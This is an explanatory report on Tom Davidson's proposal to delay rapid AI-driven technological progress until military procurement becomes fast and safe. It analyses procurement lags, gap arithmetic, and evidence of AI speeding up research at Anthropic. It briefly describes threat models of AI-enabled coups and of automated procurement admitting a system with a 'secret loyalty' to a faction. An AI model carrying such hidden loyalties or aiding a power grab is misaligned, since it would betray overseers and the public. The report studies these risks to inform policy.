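# Slowing Technological Progress Until Military Procurement Can Keep Up Safely

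## What is the proposal, and what danger is it meant to prevent?

The proposal is to slow technological progress until the military can adopt new systems quickly while still checking that they work and are safe. It is meant for a future in which artificial intelligence makes science and engineering advance many times faster than they do today. Armed forces buy their equipment through long official procedures. If those procedures don't speed up too, a company or a small faction could get far better weapons than the official military for a small fraction of the military's budget.

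The proposal comes from Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought, an institute in Oxford that studies the impact of AI. He made it in a forum post, *Accelerating tech progress + slow military procurement → cheap decisive strategic advantage*. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let one actor dominate all others, and Davidson worries that such a lead could become cheap.

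### From slow buying to a cheap victory

Davidson starts from two premises. People who expect AI systems to take over AI research commonly expect this to speed up technological progress in general. People from Washington also tell him that the government and the military will be very slow to adopt the new technology.

Davidson then supposes that technology advances 30 times faster than in recent history and that the military takes three years to field something new. In those three years there would be 90 years of progress at the old rate, which he rounds up to 100, so soldiers would receive equipment about a century of progress behind the best available. With a one-year delay, the gap would still be 30 years, enough in his view to put the military in a different technological era.

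Weapons change a great deal in a century. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Will MacAskill and other researchers at Forethought, lists jet aircraft, radar, stealth, satellite reconnaissance, unmanned drones and the atomic bomb among the developments of 1925 to 2025. In Davidson's scenario, one force has all of these and its opponent has none.

The United States military budget for fiscal year 2026 is about $1 trillion, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. Davidson suggests that a rival whose technology is 30 to 100 years ahead could win with a hundredth of that, or $10 billion. The rival would have overmatch, a military advantage so large that the weaker side cannot resist effectively. Davidson gives no calculation or historical case to support the hundredth. It is a guess at how far quality can make up for quantity, and the rest of the argument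 depends heavily on it.

In most markets, a slow buyer loses out to a competitor that adopts new technology faster. Defence has no such correction, because only the military has legitimate authority to procure weapons, and Davidson regards it as too bureaucratic to use that authority in time. A law-abiding firm with a superb new drone can offer it to the Pentagon, but it cannot field a drone army of its own. The opportunity to use the new technology therefore remains open, and it grows every year that technology advances faster than the military buys it.

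That leaves actors willing to break the rules, and Davidson considers two. One is a private company, which might have the newest technology in house but has no lawful claim to an arsenal. The other is a clique inside the government that bypasses standard procurement. Its members would already hold office and might be able to pass off their purchases as state business. Davidson does not discuss how either would hide a factory, train people to use the weapons, or govern afterwards. Research on AI-enabled coups, some of it by Davidson, addresses some of those questions. In such a coup, a small group seizes power by relying on AI in place of human supporters.

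The same mismatch worries people concerned with foreign enemies. In a paper on international security, OpenAI considers a world in which AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster by 2030. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines, which carry nuclear missiles and deter an attack because an enemy cannot find them. OpenAI estimates that before the last of the twelve is first deployed, submarine detection would already be fifty years past the level that planners would have expected at the end of the boat's service life. *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, an article from the US Army War College's press, argues that American acquisition already cannot match the speed at which China adapts. In both cases another state benefits from the lag. Davidson's post is about someone at home benefiting from it, which is a different problem because the usual defences against a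 foreign army (borders, alliances, spies abroad) do little against a company headquartered in the same country.

### Faster ideas, faster production, and the buying of weapons

Davidson's remedies refer to two kinds of acceleration that are easy to run together.

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems do AI research and so make AI capabilities advance ever faster. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI systems, or more capable ones, and those systems find still better algorithms. Whether this loop builds up or peters out depends on the returns to research, as 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* explains. If doubling the research effort on a fixed number of chips at least doubles the quality of the algorithms, each round of improvement sets off another of the same size or larger. Otherwise, the rounds shrink. Estimates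 from past research leave room for either outcome, though 80,000 Hours sees a good chance that the returns are high enough, at least until the loop runs into some other limit.

Davidson's argument depends on how much the rest of technology speeds up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from Forethought, estimates this from growth rates. In early 2025, the cost of running an AI model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the stock of computing power for running such models was growing about 2.5 times a year. Together, these trends could increase the number of AI workers at a given level of ability about 25-fold in a year, while total human research effort grows by less than 5%. Once AI's share of the work rivals the human share, research as a whole starts to grow at something closer to the AI rate, and the paper forecasts a century of technological progress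 in under ten years. Davidson's factor of 30 is faster still, equivalent to a century of progress in a little over three years.

They expect progress to speed up most in mathematics, computer science and anything that researchers can simulate, and less in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development. Weapons fall between the two, because engineers can improve software on a computer but eventually have to test missiles in flight.

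An industrial explosion is a period in which AI and robots build more factories, power plants and robots, so that physical production grows ever faster. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, which they call a rough research note, expect it to start after the intelligence explosion and proceed more slowly. They divide it into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years, according to the forum version of the note. In the second, robots replace the human workers, and the stock of factories and robots could double about once a year. Ten doublings would multiply it roughly a thousandfold. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines assemble things to order.

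The intelligence explosion speeds up research, and the industrial explosion speeds up production. The first could go on for some time without the second, so that new aircraft designs, for example, would still have to be built in existing factories. An attacker who needs only malicious software could rely on research alone, but one who needs a hundred thousand drones has to manufacture them. A limit on production might therefore stop the attacker who needs drones even if a limit on research had failed.

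Procurement is the process by which a military specifies, buys, tests and fields equipment or software. In the United States, officials first decide what a system must do, then find money and sign contracts, and then have ordinary troops try the product under realistic conditions. Even a route that the Pentagon considers rapid aims to field technology within five years, according to The Cipher Brief's *A Bridge Too Small*. Some of that time goes to paperwork and some to test and evaluation, which checks that a system works and is safe before forces rely on it. Cutting those trials to save time may therefore create a new danger while removing an old one.

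Procurement is also a good example of what *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calls asymmetric acceleration. If everything sped up together, the same events would simply happen sooner. When only technology speeds up, the effect is the same as slowing down everything else. The paper compares this to a world where the inventions of the last hundred years arrive on their actual dates, but everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. A procurement officer would experience a tenfold acceleration this way, and Davidson's acceleration is three times as large.

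### Three remedies

Davidson suggests three responses and ends his list with the word "Others?".

He first suggests making procurement much faster during an intelligence explosion, so that official forces quickly absorb new AI systems and the technologies that AI produces. He thinks this probably means automating procurement. He adds that the idea is counterintuitive from some AI safety perspectives, because many people's instinct is to delay the military use of AI. One reason for caution is the Brennan Center's warning that reliance on AI could desensitise soldiers to killing. American defence leaders nevertheless want to move faster. Courtney recounts in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has called the acquisition of new weapons technology "unacceptably slow", and that in January 2026 he directed his department to become an "AI-first" force.

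The second remedy is to delay rapid technological progress until procurement has become, in Davidson's words, "super fast + safe". He says this might in practice involve delaying the intelligence explosion, the industrial explosion or both. If a government slows AI for five years but leaves its procurement rules alone, it faces the same danger five years later. Delay therefore helps only if the government uses the time to carry out the first remedy.

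His third remedy is better monitoring, to make sure nobody is secretly building military technology. This is meant to stop anyone from exploiting the gap between the military and the newest technology, without narrowing the gap itself. If monitoring worked very well, this argument for a delay would be much weaker.

Davidson's reason for delay is narrower than the usual ones. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the course of AI, proposed delaying superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040 so that the world would be ready for it. Readiness in that plan covers many things, whereas Davidson's delay would end once military procurement could keep up safely, whatever the year. This makes the delay's purpose easier to state, though someone would still have to judge when procurement was fast and safe enough.

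### How much Davidson has said about it

Davidson's post is a few hundred words long, and two sentences of it discuss the delay. Davidson does not say how long a delay might last, who would enforce it or what it would cost. The post is undated but was online by 10 February 2026. The copy on GreaterWrong, a site that mirrors forum posts, has no replies.

Davidson's comments on the Effective Altruism Forum about pausing AI in general give some idea of the form a delay might take. He tends to think the world can manage only a limited number of pauses, so timing matters. He would prefer an international pause in two years to one now, because AI would by then be better able to help with the problems the pause is meant to solve. He also leans towards slowing down over stopping outright, if the total delay is the same, since developers could then deal with problems as they arise. He calls all of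 this very tentative, and he does not mention procurement. If the same reasoning applies there, the best time for a delay would be late, when AI can already do much of the work of specifying and testing equipment, though waiting that long would also let the gap start to open.

He has also joined the argument over the 2040 plan. The AI Futures Project counts him among its constructive critics in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, and its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, discussed his feedback on a podcast from Lawfare, a publication on law and national security.

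Forethought's other work on decisive advantage looks mainly at countries. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world. On 10 November 2026, the institute's newsletter, *ForeWord* (2026), announced an episode in which Davidson and Avi Parrack, a former Forethought researcher, ask whether American dominance in space launch could break nuclear deterrence. The episode's list of topics does not include procurement. The short post remains the main statement of the idea, and anyone assessing it has to draw most of the evidence from other fields.

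### What has to be true

Davidson asserts most of what his argument needs without defending it. It comes down to these questions:

- Do armed forces really take years to adopt new technology, and would they stay that slow once AI could do much of the work and the danger was plain to see?
- Would the technologies that decide wars speed up anything like 30 times, given that many of them need physical trials and factories? And does a lag of a few years then leave a military as far behind as the multiplication implies?
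- Could a group with $10 billion and much newer weapons actually defeat a force with a million people, large stockpiles and nuclear arms? The group would have to build, test and learn to use its own equipment, and to keep all of it secret.
- Can procurement become fast without becoming unsafe? An automated buying process that let through a system with a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one person or group, would hand the clique its army.
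- Is there any practical way to slow the intelligence explosion or the industrial explosion, including in countries that do not want to?
- Have states ever managed to hold back a military technology that they knew how to build, and for how long?
- What would people lose while they waited, and would the wait make other dangers from AI smaller or larger?
- Would faster procurement and better monitoring do the job on their own, so that nobody needs the delay?

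## Why do armed forces take years to adopt new technology?

A large American weapons programme takes a little over 12 years on average to give troops a first usable version. The *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, covers 104 of the Pentagon's costliest programmes, with a combined price of more than $2.4 trillion. The 12-year average, which rose this year, includes only the major programmes among them.

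The three-year delay in Davidson's scenario looks short compared with 12 years. But the 12-year figure doesn't measure quite what his argument depends on, and a few weapons have reached troops in months.

### From a requirement to a trained unit

An American weapons programme begins with a requirement, an official statement of what the system has to do. Reviewing requirements is slow, but the bigger problem is that officials usually fix the requirement before design work starts, and building to it then takes years. If the technology or the enemy changes in the meantime, the military may get a weapon that meets the requirement but is obsolete.

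Then the programme needs money. Planning a budget and getting it through Congress normally takes two years, according to *Move Fast and Scale*, by Kathleen Hicks, deputy secretary of defence under President Biden, and Aaron Sherman, her speechwriter. When Congress misses its deadline, it passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that largely keeps each budget line at its old amount. The Pentagon spent nearly five years in total under such laws between 2011 and 2023. A new programme has no line in the old budget, so it usually has to wait.

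Signing a development contract too early can delay a new weapon. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) traces many delays to how programmes are funded. Officials have to secure money years ahead, before anyone knows whether the design is feasible, and an office that doesn't commit its money quickly may lose it to another programme. So offices sign big development contracts and find the problems afterwards. The Navy ordered six Constellation-class frigates, for more than $3.4 billion, before it had finished the basic design. In November 2025 it stopped work on four of them.

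Development takes longer when a programme has to invent part of what it is building. The Pentagon grades technologies on a readiness scale from 1 to 9, and GAO generally considers a technology mature at level 7, roughly where a prototype has worked in realistic conditions. Moving up a single level can take several years, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to ‘struggle’ with key weapons development timelines*. People can also disagree about the level. The Army's programme office for one new air-defence missile judged some technologies less mature than the contractors had reported, and couldn't say definitively why.

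Testing comes next, and American law requires field trials. The Navy's Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, shows how long this stage can last. Jake Steckler, a former Army aviation officer who is now a researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, recounts its history in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Commanders urgently requested the Fire Scout in 2011, the Navy signed a contract in 2012, and the aircraft flew in 2013. The Navy cleared it for operations in 2019, after six more years of development and safety assessments. After a series of accidents, the Navy decided in 2024 to get rid of it.

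Production also causes delays. Breaking Defense reports that the first 13 follow-on ships in the newest version of the Arleigh Burke destroyer are 55 months behind schedule because shipyards struggle to hire at current wages, supply chains are slow and the design keeps changing. The Navy started work on the Orca, a large underwater drone, in 2017 and received the first prototype in September 2025.

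Even after a weapon is finished, armed forces must train people to use it. The Army trains operators of its more advanced drones for at least a year. In May 2023, Washington agreed to provide Ukraine with F-16 fighters, a decades-old design. The first jets arrived in August 2024, and Ukraine needed several more months before it could fly them consistently, even though it was at war.

Doctrine, the official guidance on how to fight with a weapon, can stay wrong for years. From 2014 the Army paired Apache helicopters with Shadow drones, which took too long to launch and couldn't fly in all the weather the helicopters could. Units began leaving the drones behind when they deployed, yet the Army kept the programme until 2025. Steckler, whose squadron won an award partly for its commitment to the pairing, blames a culture that promotes people who persist and report success.

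### What the 12 years measure

GAO measures the time from a programme's official start to initial operational capability, which typically means that some units have the system in its most basic usable form and can operate and maintain it. The major programmes that have reached this point took 11 years on average, and those still on the way are expected to take more than 12. Six programmes have no new date, mostly because of long delays. GAO leaves them out of the average, so the true figure is probably higher.

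The adoption lag, unlike GAO's 12-year figure, runs from the day a technology becomes available to the day a force can use it. The figure overstates the lag when a programme has to invent the technology, because nobody had it at the start and a private rival would also have needed time to invent it. The figure can also understate the lag, because a technology may exist for years before anyone starts a programme to buy it, and most units get the new system only after the period GAO measures.

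The Pentagon's rapid five-year route, the middle tier of acquisition, works better when the technology already exists. The F-15EX, a new version of an old fighter, entered with mature technology and reached full-rate production within the five years. But of 40 programmes that joined the route between 2018 and 2025, 18 brought immature technologies, some of them at level 3 or 4. Eight of those 18 are still on the route, seven of them still with immature technology. GAO sees growing evidence that the route isn't delivering usable weapons any faster.

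Its worst example is a programme to put commercial engines on the B-52 bomber. The programme began on the five-year route, moved to the ordinary one, and is now scheduled to deliver a first capability 14 years after it started. Because the engines are a commercial product, this delay is closer than most to a pure adoption lag, though fitting them to a very old aircraft is a serious engineering job.

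GAO has recommended that the Pentagon admit only mature technologies to programmes meant to be fast. The Pentagon agreed, and GAO lists the recommendation as open. The rule ought to shorten these programmes, but it also means they start with technology that is no longer the newest.

### Which delays would a major war remove?

Slow procurement is partly a choice, and countries choose differently when they are losing a war. Steckler identifies eight barriers to military AI, using autonomous drones as his test case, and asks what would happen to those barriers in a total war against an opponent such as China.

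| Barrier | Example | Effect of a major war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Small drones can't carry enough computing power to see and decide reliably | Money and talent pour in, but the hardest problems may remain |
| Cultural inertia | Officers prefer the weapons and tactics they built their careers on | Resistance at first, then change |
| Bureaucratic processes | Several offices share responsibility for one drone | Much faster |
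| Political obstacles | Members of Congress protect old systems that provide local jobs | Among the first to fall |
| Industrial challenges | American drone makers need Chinese batteries and rare earths | Output grows, but shortages of some parts last for years |
| Testing and evaluation | Troops need evidence that a system is reliable | Faster, with a minimum standard still in place |
| Integration | Units need training, spare parts and free radio frequencies | Still hard, whatever the urgency |
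| Oversight | A human commander has to approve the use of force | Some steps get faster, but human approval stays |

These are one analyst's forecasts, based on interviews and historical analogies. The analogies are mixed. America armed itself very quickly in the Second World War, but it had two years to prepare before it joined. It also rushed the B-29 bomber into production before testing was complete, and engine problems destroyed more B-29s than the enemy did. Smaller wars have done less to speed up procurement. When roadside bombs were killing Americans in Iraq, troops urgently requested mine-resistant vehicles, and Steckler writes that delays of several years led to hundreds of deaths.

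This matters for Davidson's scenario because a faction preparing a coup would try to look as unthreatening as possible. The barriers that fear can remove would therefore remain until the attack, when it might be too late to buy anything. Steckler similarly concludes that in a war with China, what the military has built and trained with beforehand will matter far more than what it improvises during the fighting.

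He is also writing about today's AI. He doesn't consider AI that could write the specifications, check the contracts and do much of the engineering. Such AI would presumably reduce the paperwork and some of the technical problems first, but factories, training and human approval would still take time.

### Why some weapons arrive quickly

In August 2023 Hicks announced Replicator, an initiative to field several thousand cheap autonomous drones within 18 to 24 months. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) cites a former defence official who said that the Pentagon had fielded only hundreds by the deadline. The exact number is classified, according to The Washington Times (2025). T.S. Allen, who directed the project until a few months before the deadline, said it was on track when he left (Maher, 2025, *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid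 mass drone fielding deadline*). Officials also point to thousands more drones on contract, MeriTalk reports. That may be a respectable result for two years, but soldiers can't use those drones until they are delivered.

Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that bureaucracy was a main cause of the shortfall. Hicks had given the project no budget line of its own, to avoid creating a new bureaucracy, so the money came through the Army, Navy and other services, which insisted on their existing contracts. A committee from the services chose the drones. Most of those delivered by the deadline were Switchblades, which cost roughly $100,000 each, while most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000. One office managed the Switchblade as an aircraft and another as a munition. Responsible Statecraft, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that some of the systems were unfinished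 or existed only as a concept when they were chosen.

The LUCAS attack drone did much better. SpektreWorks, a firm with possibly as few as fifteen employees, won a $30 million contract for it in summer 2025, and the drone was flying in combat against Iran less than a year later. A photograph published with Hicks and Sherman's history shows LUCAS drones at an American base in the region on 23 November. SpektreWorks had a head start because it copied Iran's Shahed drone. Nobody outside the programme seems to know how many the firm could build.

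Ukraine has gone furthest in speeding up adoption. Before 2022, it took one to two years on average to test and approve an unmanned system. It has cut this to as little as two weeks. A failure matters little when drones are cheap and plentiful, and a Ukrainian soldier told Steckler that if one goes bad, "we simply stop using it." But the two weeks cover only testing and approval. Soldiers say a pilot needs about three months of training to be even minimally effective, and Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025.

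The Pentagon's earlier purchase of mine-resistant vehicles for Iraq had much in common with these successes. Once Defense Secretary Robert Gates backed the vehicles, the Pentagon deployed tens of thousands of them, and casualties among their passengers were about 75 percent lower than in Humvees. Hicks and Sherman explain that the programme used proven technology, required little beyond the essentials, and ran testing and production at the same time. It also had constant support from senior leaders and an almost unlimited budget, which its former manager in the Marine Corps said most programmes could never have.

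The fast cases had a design or parts that already worked, and a war that made people impatient. The drones were also cheap enough to throw away. Starting with mature technology carries over to major systems such as submarines and missile defence, as the F-15EX showed, but testing by trial and error mostly doesn't. If a cheap drone fails at the front, the unit can use another one, whereas a submarine that fails may kill its crew. Steckler makes the same distinction and thinks the most advanced aircraft probably deserve years of careful evaluation.

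Urgency is also hard to reproduce. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* puts the usual time from concept to deployment in Western programmes at five to ten years. It argues that peacetime armies can borrow some of Ukraine's methods, such as placing engineers with combat units. But these armies don't face the threat to national survival that makes people accept the risks.

### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

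The Pentagon has recently changed much of this system. In 2025 it abolished the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, its notoriously burdensome process for approving requirements. It also replaced its programme executive offices with portfolio acquisition executives, who each control a family of weapons. Under this arrangement, one person could have bought both halves of the Switchblade. The Pentagon's acquisition strategy of November 2025 raised the possibility of a new route for assembling and delivering commercial products within 24 months of a request from commanders. The Pentagon has also cut the staff of its central testing office by nearly three quarters.

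Congress added reforms in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, the annual law that sets military policy. The act requires the defence secretary to make sure the buying system delivers quickly and puts its users' needs first. It also encourages the Pentagon to buy commercial products and to manage weapons in groups instead of one programme at a time.

It is too early to see much effect from the reforms. GAO's 12-year average can't be used to judge them, because it covers programmes that mostly began long before. Current practice is a better guide, and it isn't encouraging. Commercial firms release products quickly by starting with only the essential features and improving them later. Of 23 programmes on the Pentagon's five-year route, 14 told GAO that they had no plans to do this. Most programmes also reported staffing problems. The Pentagon lost about 8 percent of its civilian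 workforce in 2025, leaving fewer people to carry out the reforms.

The history of reform gives more reason for doubt. A US Army study of acquisition reform from 1960 to 2009 concluded that successive reviews had reached the same general findings and produced only minor improvements. Central control has also disappointed. A single joint office has run the F-35 fighter program for the three US services that fly it since 2001, yet the original development finished more than a decade late.

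LUCAS is the best evidence that the Pentagon can now buy quickly, but its contract came through a programme that dates from 2022, so the recent reforms don't explain that speed. A Ukrainian manufacturer with a British partner won the first phase of a newer competition, Drone Dominance, by more than ten points out of a hundred. The Pentagon may be able to move fastest when it buys equipment that somebody else has already tried in battle.

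### Is China faster?

*Constraint Breeds Lethality* contends that China adopts military technology quickly. China has a policy of military-civil fusion, which moves commercial technology into the armed forces through permanent channels, and the state sets technical standards for AI directly. The article also points to Chinese exercises with swarms of unmanned boats. These make quick adoption plausible, but the article infers it from public signs and gives no adoption times. An exercise is evidence that a force owns some equipment, but not of how long the force took to get it or how many units can use it.

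There is better evidence for Russia, where the makers of the Lancet attack drone respond within weeks when operators report a weakness. But Russia, like Ukraine, is improving a cheap weapon during a war. In Britain, faster procurement is still an ambition, with a minister calling for procurement times to fall from six years to two.

### How long is the lag?

The ranges below are rough estimates for today's armed forces, because GAO's average covers only major programmes and the evidence on software and cheap drones comes from a handful of cases.

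| Type of technology | Fast case | Slow case | Rough adoption lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Ukrainian developers send updates to units at the front as the fighting goes on | A new control system for GPS satellites, cancelled in 2026 after 13 years and more than $7 billion | Weeks to a year on existing equipment, a decade or more for a large custom system |
| Cheap drones | LUCAS, in combat less than a year after the contract | Replicator, hundreds delivered in two years against a goal of thousands | A few months to two years, and longer for large numbers |
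| Major platforms | F-15EX, at full production within five years | B-52 engines, 14 years to a first capability | Five to fourteen years |

How long armed forces take to adopt software depends heavily on whether people trust it. In 2024, while the US Navy was fighting Houthi forces from Yemen, the captain of one warship put off installing an AI update because of doubts about using it in combat, a Navy officer told Steckler, although the software was ready and the ship could run it.

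Davidson's three-year delay falls between the adoption times for cheap drones and major platforms. A faction with $10 billion could afford very few bombers or submarines, so it would presumably buy software and drones, which the military can adopt fastest. Against such an attacker, the one-year delay that Davidson also considers may be more accurate, provided that officials know what to buy and feel some urgency about buying it. Without that urgency, the better guide is Replicator, which took two years for only a few hundred drones.

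## How far behind could a slow military fall?

Davidson's 90-year gap assumes that the attacker can use a new technology on the day it appears. But a faction would first have to build its weapons, test them and learn to fight with them, and every month it spends on this reduces its lead.

### Working out the gap

Let *s* be the speed-up, meaning how many years of ordinary progress technology makes in one calendar year. Let *L* be the military's adoption lag and *l* the rival's, both in years. The military's newest equipment uses the best technology of *L* years ago, and the rival's uses the best technology of *l* years ago. What separates them is the progress that happened in between:

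gap = *s* × (*L* − *l*) years of ordinary progress

In his post, Davidson multiplies 30 by 3, which treats *l* as zero. If the rival needs a year, the gap is 30 × 2, or 60 years. If both sides need a year, as they might with cheap drones, there is no gap, however fast technology advances. The formula and the resulting figures extend Davidson's multiplication and aren't his own.

| How much slower the military is than its rival (*L* − *l*) | Gap at *s* = 2 | Gap at *s* = 10 | Gap at *s* = 30 |
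|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 4 months | under 2 years | 5 years |
| 6 months | 1 year | 5 years | 15 years |
| 1 year | 2 years | 10 years | 30 years |
| 2 years | 4 years | 20 years | 60 years |
| 3 years | 6 years | 30 years | 90 years |

Suppose a military could safely trail its rival by five years of progress at the old pace. That number is arbitrary, though it is about the lag the Pentagon accepts today when it uses its rapid five-year route. If technology advanced thirty times as fast as it used to, the military could be at most two months slower than its rival. At ten times as fast, it could be at most six months slower. If it stayed two years slower, technology could advance at most 2.5 times as fast as it used to.

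The gap also takes time to open. One year into a thirtyfold speed-up, a rival with no lag has 30 years of new technology, while a military with a three-year lag is receiving equipment designed two years before the speed-up began. The gap is then 32 years. It reaches 90 only if the speed-up lasts for three years. If progress falls back to its old rate after one year, the gap never gets much beyond 32. Davidson's scenario therefore requires very fast progress that lasts as long as the military's procurement lag.

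### What a pause would do to the gap

Suppose all technological progress stops when the military is 90 years' worth of technology behind. The military keeps receiving equipment developed before the stop, so the gap falls to 60 years after one year, 30 after two and zero after three. In general, a full pause closes the gap once the pause has lasted as long as the military's lag, which is three years here. This timeline is optimistic because it assumes that soldiers can absorb 30 years' worth of new technology every year, but the US Army needed more than a decade to drop a bad pairing of helicopters and drones.

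Once progress restarts, the pause has a lasting benefit only if officials used it to speed up procurement. If procurement still takes three years and technology again advances at 30 times the normal rate, the gap returns to 30 years within a year and reaches 90 within three. If officials cut procurement time to one year, the gap would settle at 30 years, and if they cut it to two months, it would settle at five.

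A government could also limit the rate of progress and raise the limit as procurement improved. To keep the gap at five years, it could allow a speed-of-progress multiple of 2.5 while the military was two years slower than a potential rival, 5 when it was one year slower, and 30 when it was two months slower. This would fit Davidson's leaning towards slowing down over stopping. Someone would have to measure both the speed of technological progress and the military's lag, and neither is easy to measure.

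Pausing only AI research might not close the gap, because people would still have the AI that already exists. If engineers were using it to develop weapons ten times faster than before, they could continue, and the gap would stay the same size. To close it, a government would also have to restrict how people use existing AI. This counts against pausing late, which Davidson tentatively prefers, because a later pause would leave weapons development running at a higher speed.

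### Where a thirtyfold speed-up could come from

Davidson doesn't explain why he chose 30. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give the best-developed estimate of the speed-up in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, where they argue that a century of progress in under a decade is more likely than not. That would make *s* at least 10.

MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard economic model in which each advance in a field takes more research effort than the last, and researchers working in parallel each get less done. In this model, making a century of progress in ten years requires research effort to roughly double each year, reaching about 600 times its starting level by the end of the decade. Nearly all of the increase has to come from AI. The decade starts when AI systems can collectively do as much research as people, which they expect within twenty years and perhaps much sooner.

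Their conservative case matters most for a policy of delay. It assumes that developers can no longer increase the compute they use to train AI, and that AI doesn't set off a feedback loop by improving its own software. Algorithms still get 2.5 times more efficient each year, and the compute for running AI systems doubles each year. Together these raise AI research effort fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. In the model, this produces more than 300 years of progress in that decade, an average speed-up of just over 30 times. Davidson's number is therefore close to the model's conservative result, before any allowance for the physical side of research.

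In this scenario, only training compute stops growing. The stock of chips that run AI systems still grows a thousandfold, and somebody has to build and power them. People sometimes say the speed-up would happen even if compute stopped growing, which overstates the claim.

The assumption about algorithms is also open to doubt. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) discusses evidence that past improvements in algorithms have paid off mainly in larger training runs. If the same is true of future improvements, they will stop helping soon after training compute stops growing, and the conservative case is too optimistic. But Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that developers may have looked for algorithms that work at large scale because they expected to have more compute, and might look for different ones if they didn't.

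MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that experiments, laboratories and slow trials will hold research back, so they assume that a century of progress in a decade needs 10,000 times the research effort instead of roughly 1,000. This tenfold allowance is a guess, but the conservative case leaves a thousandfold margin. They also expect a huge supply of AI researchers to get more out of each experiment, reuse old data, and replace some physical tests with simulations, including in robotics and materials science.

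Their other reply works less well for weapons. They point out that overall progress is an average, so the fields that need few experiments could supply a century of it in a decade even if the others made no progress. That is a fair claim about progress in general, but a faction that wants to beat an army needs progress in particular things, such as motors, batteries, sensors and explosives. A century of new mathematics might help it break codes but wouldn't give it a better missile. The *s* in the formula should be the speed-up in whatever the attacker plans to use, which is probably well below the average for anything physical.

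### Could AI research accelerate itself?

A feedback loop in AI software would push *s* higher. MacAskill and Moorhouse think such a loop is about as likely as not. They also think the software has a lot of room to improve, because by some measures today's language models learn about 100,000 times less efficiently than people. They estimate that the loop could add the equivalent of a millionfold increase in training compute within the decade.

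Cunningham and colleagues work out what such a loop requires, building on a theory that Davidson and three economists published in 2026. They multiply three quantities:

- how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows;
- how much research effort grows when AI becomes more capable;
- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve.

The loop can sustain itself, without any more people or chips, only if the product is above one.

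The first quantity is about 1, because algorithms and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The third is about 6.5 if capability is measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI into one number. The second therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model scoring one point higher on the index has to make research at least 15 percent more productive. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, two models from the AI company Anthropic.

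Nobody has measured this directly. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate it from reports by Anthropic's engineers, who said that AI made them four times as productive after a rise of 16 points, or about 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated. On these numbers, the loop was too weak to sustain itself in September 2026, although it was getting stronger.

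They also list ways it could stall. Research might run short of human judgement, compute for experiments, or good data. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. AI might also become very good at narrow tasks with quick, checkable answers, such as programming, while remaining mediocre elsewhere. The military would then fall behind in cyberweapons first and in aircraft much later, if at all.

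### AI research at Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace

Newer evidence has made part of this out of date. Anthropic has a policy that treats an AI-driven doubling in the pace of its AI progress as a warning that it needs stronger safeguards. In July 2026, Anthropic judged that its new model, Claude Opus 5, did not cross this threshold. In August it said the same of its models in general and invited METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from AI, to check.

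METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's version of the capabilities index (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Taking other evidence into account, METR estimates that the speed-up is about twofold, and possibly anywhere from 1.3 to 3, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*.

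METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Its estimate that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration is much less certain, as CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* notes. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but METR doubts they could have sustained it for a year.

People disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that models from as early as July had done so, but agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, reads the evidence as showing that the threshold has been crossed, in her article *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right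 now* (2026). The same week, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say exactly how much (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative. McCandlish defends the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. The findings also cover only one company and depend mainly on tasks that are easy to score. Even so, METR had far better access than anyone else outside Anthropic, and its estimate is the best available.

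Doubling the pace of progress would have a modest effect on the gap. If weapons technology also advanced twice as fast, a military three years slower than its rival would be behind by six years of progress at the old pace. METR measured progress in AI, though, and its findings may not carry over to weapons.

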